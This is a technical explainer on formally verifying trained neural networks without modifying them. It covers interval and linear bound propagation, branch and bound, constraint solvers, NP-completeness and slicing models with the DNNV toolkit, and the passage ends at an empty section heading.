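# Formal verification of trained neural networks without modifying them

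## What is proved, and about which network

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that a stated property holds for every input in a given set. The set is usually infinite, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by a small amount per pixel, or every position of an approaching aircraft within certain distances and angles. A program called a verifier takes the network and the property and tries to prove the property or find an input that violates it.

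The deployed model, meaning the trained network in use with its weights fixed, is the one that ultimately matters. A verifier can analyze that model without changing it, or analyze another network that is easier to verify. In the second case, the value of the proof depends on how the two networks are related.

### A network as a graph of operations

A trained network is a fixed function, N, that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. ONNX, a common file format for trained networks, stores this function as a graph in which each node is an operation and each arrow carries the result of one operation to the next.

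Knowing four operations is enough to follow most of the literature. An affine layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, sums them and adds a constant. A convolution does the same with one small set of weights, applied at every position of an image. After training, batch normalisation subtracts a fixed mean from each value, divides by a fixed spread, then scales and shifts the result by further constants. All three are affine, meaning that equal steps in the input produce equal steps in the output. The fourth operation, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The bend in this function at zero makes verification hard. A weighted sum followed by a ReLU makes one neuron, which is "on" when the sum is positive.

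Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use a very small network as their running example. It has one input, two hidden neurons and one output, and it computes

N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

If x is 3, the first neuron gives 3 and the second gives 0, so the output is 3. If x is −2, the first gives 0 and the second gives 2, so the output is −2. The output always equals the input. The network has no practical use, but it is small enough to check every claim about it by hand.

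### The verification problem

A specification, or property, has two parts: a condition φ on the inputs and a condition ψ that the outputs must then meet. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, call them the pre-condition and the post-condition. The task is to prove that

for all x: if φ(x) holds, then ψ(N(x)) holds.

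Verifiers generally search for a counterexample, an input x for which φ(x) holds and ψ(N(x)) fails. The property is true exactly when no counterexample exists.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a specification for the function f(x) = x that fits the two-neuron network. The input condition is that x lies within 0.1 of 1, and the output condition is that the result is at least 1. The property is false, since x = 0.99 satisfies the input condition and produces 0.99. If the output only has to be at least 0.9, the property is true. This is because on this range the first neuron is always on and the second always off, so the output is x, which is never below 0.9.

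A verifier's answers describe the result of its search for a counterexample, and newcomers tend to read them the wrong way round. "Unsat", for unsatisfiable, means that no counterexample exists, so the property holds. "Sat" means that the verifier has found one, and "unknown" means that it could not decide. Specification files follow the same convention. In VNN-LIB, the standard language for giving specifications to verifiers, a line asserting that output 0 is at most output 1 describes the failure, and the user hopes to prove that output 0 is always larger. Some papers, such as *Learning to Split* (2025), also use the word "property" for the bad behaviour itself. Here a property is always what one wants to be true.

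Anyone can confirm a "sat" by running the network on the counterexample, but accepting an "unsat" requires either trusting the verifier or obtaining a separate proof that a second program can check. Soundness is therefore important, because a sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. A complete verifier always reaches a definite answer if it has enough time and memory. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) covers only sound methods, many of which are incomplete. A sound but incomplete method can still be very useful, since its "unsat" is as reliable as a complete method's, although it more often ends without a definite answer.

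In practice, a complete verification method may not finish in the time available. Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Their own method is complete, but it timed out on several of the cases they tried.

A soundness proof also applies to the method on paper, and not necessarily to the program that implements it. Katz and colleagues proved their calculus sound but acknowledged that the proof did not guarantee the soundness of their implementation, which used rounded floating-point arithmetic. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the 2023 VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, in which the verifier Marabou reported every property in a set of image-recognition problems as proved. The organisers later traced the result to a fault in how Marabou used an external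 solver.

### Two kinds of property

The property that researchers study most is local robustness: all inputs within a small distance of a given input get the same classification. For an input x and a radius δ, it requires that

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ: N assigns x′ the same class as x.

The symbol ‖·‖∞ stands for the largest change in any single input number. For an image, the condition allows every pixel value to change by up to δ at once, up or down. A network can be locally robust at an image it misclassifies, for example if it classifies a stop sign and every nearby image as a speed limit sign. Many benchmarks therefore start from images that the network already classifies correctly.

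Other properties come from the network's task. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which advises an aircraft whether to turn when another one, the intruder, comes near. Developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory in certified avionics hardware. Researchers then trained neural networks as a possible replacement. The prototype that Katz and colleagues examined has 45 networks and needs less than three megabytes of memory.

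Each of the 45 networks takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Which network runs depends on the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. It scores five options ("clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the option with the lowest score becomes the advice.

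Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. The third concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching:

- *Input condition:* the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, the intruder lies within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians (almost exactly opposite), one's own speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's is at least 960.
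- *Output condition:* "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

At those speeds the aircraft close the gap in less than a second, so advice to carry on would be badly wrong. The property covers 42 of the networks, excluding three that handle cases where the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the loss of vertical separation is a minute or more away. Katz and colleagues proved it for all 42 in just under eight hours of total computation.

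For the eighth property, the verifier found an input on which a network did not match the original table. Simulations had also found this discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network. Under the second property, "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scored option when the intruder is distant and slow. This property failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers then decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. A counterexample therefore shows only that the network does not meet the specification, and a person still has to decide which of them to correct.

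A successful proof is also narrow in scope. The third property is about one score at one moment, so proving it does not establish that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. That would need a model of how both aircraft move, and Katz and colleagues left combining such a model with the proof about the network to future work.

They also tested local robustness around five arbitrarily chosen inputs to one of the networks. Around the first, they found a counterexample at a radius of 0.05 and a proof at 0.025, so the true limit lies between the two. Around the fifth, a proof took six seconds at radius 0.01 and about four hours at radius 0.1. Verifiers have improved a great deal since. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, proving 139 and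 refuting 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

### Why testing does not give the same assurance

Earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues judged this insufficient for the neural networks, because a fault can lie between the tested points. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) makes the general point that a test checks one input vector, not the whole admissible set. Testing every input is impractical, even though a computer can represent only finitely many. Five inputs stored as 32-bit numbers allow up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, more than 10⁴⁸, and an image has thousands of inputs.

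Adversarial attacks search for failures instead of sampling at random, by following the network's gradients towards inputs that it is likely to get wrong. They are good at finding counterexamples, but as Brix and colleagues point out, a failed attack does not show that the property holds.

Zhou and colleagues showed that attacks can miss errors that exist in a network. They trained networks with a two-part objective. One part forced a wrong answer, by a small margin, at an input chosen in advance. The other trained the network to resist attacks on the inputs around it. They then discarded every case in which a stronger attack could still find the planted error. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks, all of which anyone relying on those attacks would have missed. Because the errors were planted deliberately, the experiment does not measure how often ordinary training produces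 errors this well hidden. Zhou and colleagues mainly wanted to test verifiers, and they exposed bugs in three leading ones, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou.

The 2026 competition provides a less artificial comparison. One entrant, SobolBox, spreads sample points over the input region, improves the most promising ones by optimisation, and returns "unsat" if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. These answers are called "high-confidence but unsound" in the tool's description in the report by Ladner and colleagues. On ACAS Xu, SobolBox found 42 of the 47 violations and received no penalties. On a set of image-generating networks, it found ten counterexamples, while the two top-scoring tools each found twelve, and it received two penalties for incorrect results. That record is respectable for many purposes, but it does not prove that any given "unsat" answer is correct.

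### The same file, the same function, or a different function

A proof always concerns one particular N, and there are three possibilities for what that N is.

A verifier can work on the deployed network file itself. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the VNN-LIB specification language deliberately keeps specifications outside the network file, so that verification can run on the same files that a product executes. But version 1.0 allowed only one network per specification, so people with a question about two networks merged them into a single ONNX file and verified that, which, as Roy and colleagues note, is not what runs in deployment. Even when checking the deployed file, many verifiers assume exact real numbers, whereas the machine running the network uses rounded arithmetic.

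The verifier may instead work on a rewritten network that computes the same function. In the two-neuron example, replacing ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) with x gives a network that has no ReLU and is trivial to verify. The two networks give the same output for every input, so any verdict on one also holds for the other. However, the argument now depends on both the property of the new network and the equality of the two functions, and a mistake in either part invalidates it. Rewriting can also make verification harder. Relusplitter, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, rewrites networks into equivalent ones on which the same property is harder to prove.

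The last possibility is that the verified network computes a different function from the original. Suppose we prune the second neuron from the example and leave ReLU(x). The two networks agree on every positive input, so testing them on positive numbers would not reveal the difference. But the pruned network's output is at least 0 for all x between −1 and 1, while the original outputs −0.5 at x = −0.5. A proof about the pruned network carries over to the original only if someone also proves a suitable relation between the two. Abstraction provides such a relation by replacing a network with a smaller one whose outputs are guaranteed to cover those of the original. Without such a relation, the proof applies to the deployed model only if the pruned network is the one deployed.

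This happens with real systems too. A learned database index can consist of several networks arranged in a tree, where the first network's prediction selects which one runs next. Verifiers could not easily handle that switch, so the people who prepared such an index for the competition trained one larger network to replace the tree.

One approach leaves the trained model unchanged and fits the statement of the property to it. DNNV's *Networks*, a documentation page for a toolkit that prepares problems for existing verifiers, describes the aim as specifying properties over "production models, rather than models designed specifically for a given specification", if necessary by selecting parts of a model or joining models together. The other approach builds, prunes or trains a network so that a verifier can prove its properties with a reasonable amount of computation. One example is certified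 training, which minimises a guaranteed bound on the worst-case loss.

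## How a verifier reaches an answer

Developers use the same kinds of verifier whether they leave a trained network unchanged or modify it to make it easier to verify. Most verifiers compute guaranteed bounds on the network's values. If those bounds are too loose to decide the property, the verifier splits the problem into cases and computes bounds for each one.

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is large enough to show every step. The inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and

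h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂.

The property to verify is y ≤ 2.5. It is true because the maximum of y is 2, which it reaches at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Below, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ are the inputs to the two ReLUs.

### Intervals

The cheapest method, interval propagation, carries a lower and an upper limit through the network one layer at a time. To find the largest possible value of a weighted sum, it takes the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight. The smallest possible value uses the opposite limits. For a layer Wx + b with inputs between l and u, this gives

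lower limit = W⁺l + W⁻u + b, upper limit = W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

In the example, the calculation has three steps:

1. Both z₁ and z₂ lie between −2 and 2.
2. Both h₁ and h₂ therefore lie between 0 and 2.
3. Their sum y lies between 0 and 4.

Since 4 is more than 2.5, the answer is "unknown". But y can be 4 only if h₁ and h₂ are both 2 for the same input, and h₁ is 2 only when x₂ = 1, while h₂ is 2 only when x₂ = −1. Interval propagation doesn't account for this because it stores a separate range for each value, and the error tends to grow with every layer.

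### Linear bounds

CROWN keeps each value connected to the inputs by bounding it with a linear function of them. In *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, LeCates and Wu (2026) treat CROWN as equivalent to DeepPoly, another well-known method.

Affine layers are already linear, so only the ReLUs need attention. Suppose that a ReLU's sum z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always on and its output is z. If u is at most 0, it is always off and its output is 0. If l is negative and u positive, the neuron counts as unstable, and CROWN encloses its output between two straight lines:

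αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph bends upwards, so it never rises above this line. The lower line passes through the origin with slope α.

CROWN starts from the output and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with one of its lines until only the inputs remain. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line wherever the ReLU has a positive coefficient and the lower line wherever the coefficient is negative. In the example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so the upper line is 2(z + 2)/4 = z/2 + 1. Both coefficients are positive, hence

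y = h₁ + h₂ ≤ (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The bound is lower than the 4 from intervals because the x₂ terms cancel, but it is still too high to prove the property.

The lines depend on l and u, so a verifier has to bound the hidden layers before it can bound the output. LeCates and Wu's program first runs interval propagation to find the unstable neurons. It then makes a separate backward pass from each layer whose limits need tightening, finishing with the pass from the output. Tighter limits leave fewer neurons unstable and bring the two lines closer together for those that remain unstable.

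An extension called α-CROWN makes use of the free slope α. Every value between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can adjust the slopes by gradient steps, much as in training, and stop at any time without losing soundness. To see the effect, take a lower bound on y with the same slope for both neurons:

y ≥ αz₁ + αz₂ = 2αx₁ ≥ −2α.

A slope of 1 gives a lower bound of −2, a slope of ½ gives −1, and a slope of 0 gives 0, which is the true minimum. The upper bound of 3 does not improve, because it uses only the upper lines, whose slopes are fixed. In deeper networks, coefficients of both signs usually occur, so adjusting α can tighten the upper bound too.

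In the example, no method that approximates each ReLU separately can prove an upper bound on y below 3. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both sums are 1, and the upper lines allow h₁ and h₂ to be 1.5 each. Even an exact linear programming solver, which finds the largest value of y that all the lines permit, returns 3. Researchers call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound gets tighter bounds by splitting on unstable neurons. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes how the verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's sum is at least 0 and one where it is negative. In each case that ReLU is linear and needs no approximation. The verifier bounds each case and splits again wherever the bound is still too loose.

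| Case | Upper bound on y | Largest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | x₁ + 2 | 3 | split on z₁ |
| z₁ < 0 | 0 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | 2 | proved |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | 3 | split on z₂ |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ | 2 | proved |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ < 0 | x₁ + x₂ + 0 | 2 | proved |

The three proved cases are the leaves of the search tree. Together they cover every allowed input, so y ≤ 2 for all of them and the property holds. The method is complete because, if it continues until no unstable neurons are left, every remaining case is linear and a linear solver can decide it exactly.

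A verifier can also split the input region. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines each subproblem on the verifier's list as a part of the input region together with a set of neurons whose state is fixed. Suppose we split the example's square into quarters along x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0. Where both inputs are positive, z₁ is never negative and z₂ lies between −1 and 1. The linear bound is then y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5 ≤ 2.5, which is just enough. By symmetry, y is also at most 2.5 where x₁ is positive and x₂ is negative. In the other two quarters, y is at most 1.

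Cutting the input region works best when a network has few inputs, as the aircraft networks do. In its parallel mode, the verifier Marabou cuts the input region by default only if there are ten or fewer inputs (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024, *Marabou 2.0*). When the inputs are thousands of pixels, splitting on neurons is usually more practical.

Splitting on neurons complicates CROWN because the condition that defines a case, such as z₁ ≥ 0, is not a simple range for each input. Ordinary bound propagation ignores this condition and takes the worst value over the whole square, including inputs outside the case. In the case z₁ ≥ 0, a slope of 0 for the second neuron gives the lower bound y ≥ x₁ + x₂. The minimum of x₁ + x₂ over the whole square is −2, at x₁ = x₂ = −1, but z₁ is negative at that point, so it is outside the case.

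The method that Wang and colleagues introduced, β-CROWN, builds the condition into the bound. It subtracts β(x₁ + x₂), where β is any number that is not negative. Within the case, x₁ + x₂ is at least 0, so the subtraction can only lower the expression and the result is still a valid bound:

y ≥ x₁ + x₂ ≥ (1 − β)(x₁ + x₂).

The smallest value of the right-hand side over the square is −2 when β = 0, −1 when β = ½, and 0 when β = 1. With β = 1, a calculation over the whole square therefore gives the correct minimum for the case. Interval bounds would also have given 0 in a network this small, but in a deep network they often miss the correct minimum.

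Each split neuron has its own β, and the verifier adjusts the βs together with the slopes α. A linear programming solver can impose the same conditions directly, but it runs poorly on graphics processors, where β-CROWN can bound large batches of cases at once. Wang and colleagues found β-CROWN up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch and bound with linear programming. It became the core of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2021 competition.

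### Why no known method is fast on every network

With k unstable neurons, branch and bound may have to examine 2ᵏ cases. If all 300 ReLUs in an aircraft network were unstable, that would be more than 10⁹⁰ cases. The search is usually far shorter because each split also tightens the limits on other neurons. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, the new limits fixed all the others.

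The theorem that verification is NP-complete explains why the worst case is so hard. A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer given a suitable hint can check a "yes" answer in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In verification, "yes" means that a counterexample exists. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in the class.

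*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in both halves of the original proof. Katz and colleagues had proposed using the counterexample as the hint, but a counterexample is a list of real numbers, and their argument did not limit how many digits those numbers could have. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on-or-off state of every ReLU. With those states fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can check for a counterexample in polynomial time.

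Verification therefore takes only polynomial time for networks whose number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, however many inputs they have. The difficulty comes from the combinations of on and off states, so people who reshape networks for verification can aim for fewer unstable neurons, which leave fewer combinations to examine.

For the other half of the proof, one has to show that a fast verifier could solve a problem already known to be hard. Katz and colleagues chose 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause of a logical formula, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". They translated the formula into a network, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

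- *Not:* 1 − x turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1.
- *Or:* 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 0 if a, b and c are all 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1.
- *And:* the network adds up the results of all n clauses, and the specification asks whether the total can be n.

The clause "a or b or not c", for example, becomes 1 − ReLU(c − a − b). This is 0 only when c is true and a and b are false, the one combination that breaks the clause. A verifier that finds an input with total n has therefore found a solution to the formula, and an "unsat" result means the formula has no solution.

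An input condition can restrict x to the range from 0 to 1 but cannot require it to be exactly 0 or 1. To keep x close to 0 or 1, Katz and colleagues added neurons that compute ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a small ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. However, x = 0.5 also meets this requirement, because both ReLUs are then 0. Requiring the result to equal ε fixes this, since only x = 0 and x = 1 produce that value.

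Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and even when the weights and constants take only three values, one negative, one zero and one positive. The translation is also useful for testing verifiers. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark of networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables. Because the correct answers are known in advance, the benchmark can reveal when a verifier gives a wrong one.

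Because verification is NP-hard, a verifier that took polynomial time on every network would imply that P = NP, which is still an open question. NP-hardness does not prove that verification needs exponential time.

### Getting by with fewer cases

Much recent work is on shrinking the search tree, for example by choosing better neurons to split on. A common rule, BaBSR, scores each unstable neuron with a quick estimate of how much splitting it would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching takes the neurons with the best scores, tries out a split on each and computes the resulting bounds before choosing. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tries out two levels of splits, but only near the top of the tree, where a poor choice affects everything below it.

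One scoring rule for Marabou favours balanced splits. If a split fixes the states of *a* other neurons in one case and *b* in the other, its score is *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). A split that fixes five neurons in each case scores about 2.3, while one that fixes nine in one case and one in the other scores about 0.8.

On 235 problems whose input conditions are patterns of neuron activity, Marabou with BaBSR solved 30 without lookahead and 47 with it, an increase of 57%. This was with the depth set to five, and at four or six it solved only 36. Lookahead also makes easy problems take longer. One of them took 2.5 seconds instead of 0.2, whereas a hard one took 66 seconds instead of 538. The gains were smaller but steadier in α,β-CROWN, which already used filtered smart branching. On true properties that required splitting, lookahead made it 15 to 24% faster on average, depending on the benchmark,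 and it solved two more problems overall.

A different idea is to discard the part of the input region that a bound has already settled. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, call this clipping, and it proves the example's property without any split:

1. The first linear bound was y ≤ x₁ + 2, so y can exceed 2.5 only if x₁ is greater than 0.5.
2. The verifier therefore keeps only the inputs with x₁ between 0.5 and 1. On these, z₁ and z₂ lie between −0.5 and 2.
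3. The upper line for each ReLU becomes 2(z + 0.5)/2.5 = 0.8z + 0.4.
4. Adding the two lines gives y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4, which is below 2.5.

The calculation takes little time because it reuses a bound that the verifier has already computed. The conditions that define a case, such as z₁ ≥ 0, can be used in the same way. Without clipping, verifiers usually keep the limits on hidden neurons that they computed at the start, since recomputing them for every case takes too long. For one network with three hidden layers, Zhou and colleagues put the time for a full recomputation at 10 seconds per case, and the time for updating the stored bounds on a smaller input region at 0.3 seconds.

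What the example shows is relaxed clipping, which shrinks the range of each input. Complete clipping applies the conditions directly to the limits of individual neurons, which is more precise and more expensive. Zhou and colleagues counted the cases that α,β-CROWN needed with and without complete clipping:

| Benchmark | Cases without clipping | Cases with complete clipping | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
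| Stability of neural controllers (lsnc) | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 96% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 79% |
| Networks in computer systems (nn4sys) | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 52% |

Fewer cases do not always mean less time. On nn4sys, complete clipping took 2,846 seconds to prove 194 properties, while relaxed clipping proved the same ones in 1,194 seconds. The extra precision of complete clipping helped on harder problems. For the largest of three flight and balance control tasks, only complete clipping finished within the three-day limit, taking 29 hours. Clipping helped modestly on image classifiers. Adding it to β-CROWN raised the number of proofs from 119 to 126 on a CIFAR-100 benchmark, out of at most 168 possible, and from 135 to 140 on TinyImageNet, out of at most 157.

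The convex relaxation barrier applies to methods that treat each ReLU separately, so a verifier can also get past it by bounding several ReLUs together. In the example, each h − z/2 is at most 1, so adding the two separate bounds gives at most 2. Considered together, however,

(h₁ − z₁/2) + (h₂ − z₂/2) = (|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|)/2,

which is equal to the larger of |x₁| and |x₂| and so never exceeds 1. Since z₁/2 + z₂/2 = x₁, it follows that y ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2, which is the exact maximum.

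Joint bounds take a lot of computation. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) describes a scheme that requires 4 joint bounds for a group of two neurons, 20 for a group of three and 72 for a group of four. Shmuel and Katz therefore compute joint bounds for only two or three neurons in one layer, which they select with a rule adapted from those for choosing splits. They tested this in Marabou on 344 robustness problems for small digit classifiers, with a limit of 235 minutes per problem. Marabou solved 301 problems with a few joint bounds, 202 with DeepPoly alone and 94 with joint bounds for nearly all neurons.

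On one of the six networks, however, joint bounds for nearly all neurons settled all 36 problems, compared with 29 for the partial version. Shmuel and Katz also built the version with joint bounds everywhere themselves, and they did not compare their method with α,β-CROWN. The results are good evidence that the technique improves Marabou, but they do not show how well it would work on large image networks.

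### Verification as constraint solving

Another line of work began with solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combine logical case analysis with a procedure for arithmetic. Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex algorithm, a standard procedure for linear constraints. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function.

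In the example, the solver looks for values that satisfy the linear equations and y > 2.5. It could ignore the ReLUs at first and start with x₁ = x₂ = 0, h₁ = 2.6 and h₂ = 0. The pair z₁ and h₁ is then inconsistent, because z₁ is 0 and so h₁ should be 0. Reluplex repairs such a pair by changing one of its two values, and then corrects any values that the change has pushed outside their limits. If all pairs become consistent, it has found a counterexample. If one pair keeps needing repair, Reluplex splits on that ReLU. Katz and colleagues set the threshold at five repairs.

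No counterexample exists here, so repairs alone cannot settle the query, and the solver has to split on whether a neuron is on or off. With both neurons on, y = 2x₁, so y > 2.5 would require x₁ > 1.25. This contradicts the input condition, so the solver closes the case. When a contradiction follows from an earlier split, the solver can undo all later splits at once instead of backing up one at a time.

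Postponing the splits helped a great deal in 2017. Reluplex, which does this, solved all eight simple problems in a test where every problem had a solution and a four-hour limit. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Two of the four general SMT solvers solved two problems each, and the other two solved none.

Marabou started as a new implementation of Reluplex, but by default Marabou 2.0 adds up how far each ReLU pair is from satisfying the ReLU function and searches for values that bring this total to zero. Wu and colleagues report that this procedure consistently outperformed Reluplex. Marabou also runs DeepPoly each time the search reaches a new case, so it combines constraint solving with the bounds described above. It can also produce a proof of an "unsat" answer for a separate program to check.

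NeuralSAT uses another technique from logic solvers, learning from conflicts. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* describes how the verifier records combinations of neuron states it has found to be impossible. For example, if neuron 3 cannot be on while neuron 7 is off, the verifier can skip every later case that contains this combination.

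Verification problems can also go to a general solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. The usual encoding gives each unstable neuron a variable q that is either 0 or 1:

h ≥ z, h ≥ 0, h ≤ z + M(1 − q), h ≤ Mq,

where M is at least as large as any value that z can take, positive or negative. In the example M is 2. Setting q = 1 forces h = z, and setting q = 0 forces h = 0. The solver then searches over the values of q, which amounts to another form of branch and bound.

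Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) show in *SART* that some of these variables are unnecessary. They write ReLU(z) as (z + |z|)/2 and check whether each |z| has a positive coefficient in the quantity that the solver minimises. If it does, an ordinary linear program finds the correct minimum and the neuron needs no q. In the example, finding the minimum of y requires neither variable, but finding the maximum requires both. The method removes half of the variables, but only in the last layer of ReLUs, and they prove that the earlier layers allow no such reduction unless P = NP. To get around this, they treat each layer in turn as if it were the last. In the best cases, their verifier took 58% less time than MIPVerify, an established mixed-integer verifier, and 67% less than β-CROWN.

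The same analysis shows that the worst case is easiest when the numbers of positive and negative weights of the unstable neurons are equal or differ by one. Xu and colleagues suggest taking this into account when building networks meant to be verified.

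## Stating properties by slicing and joining deployed models

So far, every property has related one network's inputs to its final outputs. Some questions do not fit that form, such as what a pattern in a hidden layer guarantees, how a controller responds to images that its camera could really take, or how two runs of the same network compare.

### One model file, many properties

David Shriver, Sebastian Elbaum and Matthew Dwyer designed the DNNV toolkit so that users can check properties of a model without modifying it. The user writes the property in DNNP, a small language based on Python, and supplies the trained model as a separate ONNX file.

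In DNNP, N(x) stands for the network's output on x. If x is a known input, such as an image from a file, the toolkit runs the network and uses the result. If x is a variable, the expression stays symbolic and becomes part of the problem given to the verifier. Local robustness needs both cases, because N(x′), where x′ varies, must have the same class as N(x), where x is known. The specification contains no weights and no class label, so it also works for a retrained version of the model.

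Keeping specifications separate from networks saves work. Ladner and colleagues list only ten specifications for all the aircraft problems in the 2026 competition, because four of them apply to every network. When the aircraft benchmark first appeared, the verifier's source code contained the properties, so other tools could not use them without a conversion. By contrast, the benchmark of random logic formulas needs 100 networks for its 100 problems because the weights encode the formulas, and a reader has to decode a network's weights to learn what a proof about it means.

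The toolkit translates each property into a type that the chosen verifier supports, and rewrites operations that the verifier does not support, such as batch normalisation.

### Cutting the network at a hidden layer

A slice is a connected part of the model's graph, treated as a separate network. In DNNP, N[start:end] is the slice of N containing everything from position *start* up to, but not including, position *end*. Positions are counted in operations from the input, which is at position 0. In the two-input example from the previous section, the weighted sums z₁ and z₂ are at position 1, the ReLUs at position 2 and the final addition at position 3. N[:3] therefore outputs h₁ and h₂, and N[3:] takes h₁ and h₂ as inputs and adds them.

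Negative numbers count back from the output. N[:-1] drops the last operation, so here it gives the same result as N[:3]. If a network has several outputs, a further index selects one of them.

The user always supplies the full model file and does not need to save a shortened copy for each cut. But each cut's position is a count of operations, and an ONNX file can represent the same layer as one operation or as a multiplication followed by an addition. Exporting the model again with different software can therefore move the cut, so the user has to check that the slice still ends where it should.

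As an example of what slicing is for, DNNV's documentation mentions a property on the output of the third layer of a six-layer network, and refers to *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* by Gopinath and colleagues. They looked for patterns of on and off neurons that guarantee a particular output. When the pattern is in a hidden layer, they call the result a layer property. A simple one for the example is

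if h₁ ≤ 1 and h₂ ≤ 1, then y ≤ 2.

A verifier can prove this on N[3:] immediately, because both ReLUs come before the cut. In a large network, the part after the cut may be a small fraction of the whole.

A verifier treats a slice's inputs as free variables, so it can report violations that cannot occur in the full network. If h₁ and h₂ can each range from 0 to 2, it finds the counterexample h₁ = h₂ = 2, where y is 4, but no input in the square produces those two values together. An "unsat" result for the slice does hold for the whole network, on every input that meets the condition at the cut.

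That condition must then be either proved or checked while the network is running. A proof shows that the layers before the cut guarantee what the second part assumes. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong et al., 2025) computes suitable conditions automatically. For a runtime check, a small program compares h₁ and h₂ with their limits on every run and hands control to a fallback system if either exceeds its limit. The input (0.5, 0.3) gives h₁ = 0.8 and h₂ = 0.2, which pass. The input (1, 1) gives h₁ = 2, which raises an alarm even though the output, y = 2, is acceptable.

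Such a monitor is useful when a violation cannot be seen in a single run, but pointless for a limit on one output, because a program could check y directly. Suppose a verifier has proved that, in some region at the cut, small changes in the hidden values never change the class. The monitor then only has to confirm that the current values are in that region. The verifier never has to analyse the earlier layers, however large they are, but there is no longer any guarantee before deployment about how often the alarm will sound.

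Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark, safeNLP, that has a cut of this kind between two models. A language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a small classifier sorts the embeddings into two classes. Verifiers analyse only the classifier, which has 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons. In one of the benchmark's two datasets, the task is to recognise users who ask whether they are talking to a machine.

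Marco Casadio and colleagues, who proposed the benchmark, generated rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box that contains all their embeddings. The property is that the classifier gives every point in the box the right class. The two best tools settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and refuting 662. The point that refutes a property may not correspond to any real sentence, since most points in a box are not the embedding of any text. A proof does not cover a new rewording whose embedding falls outside the box.

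### Limiting the inputs to realistic images

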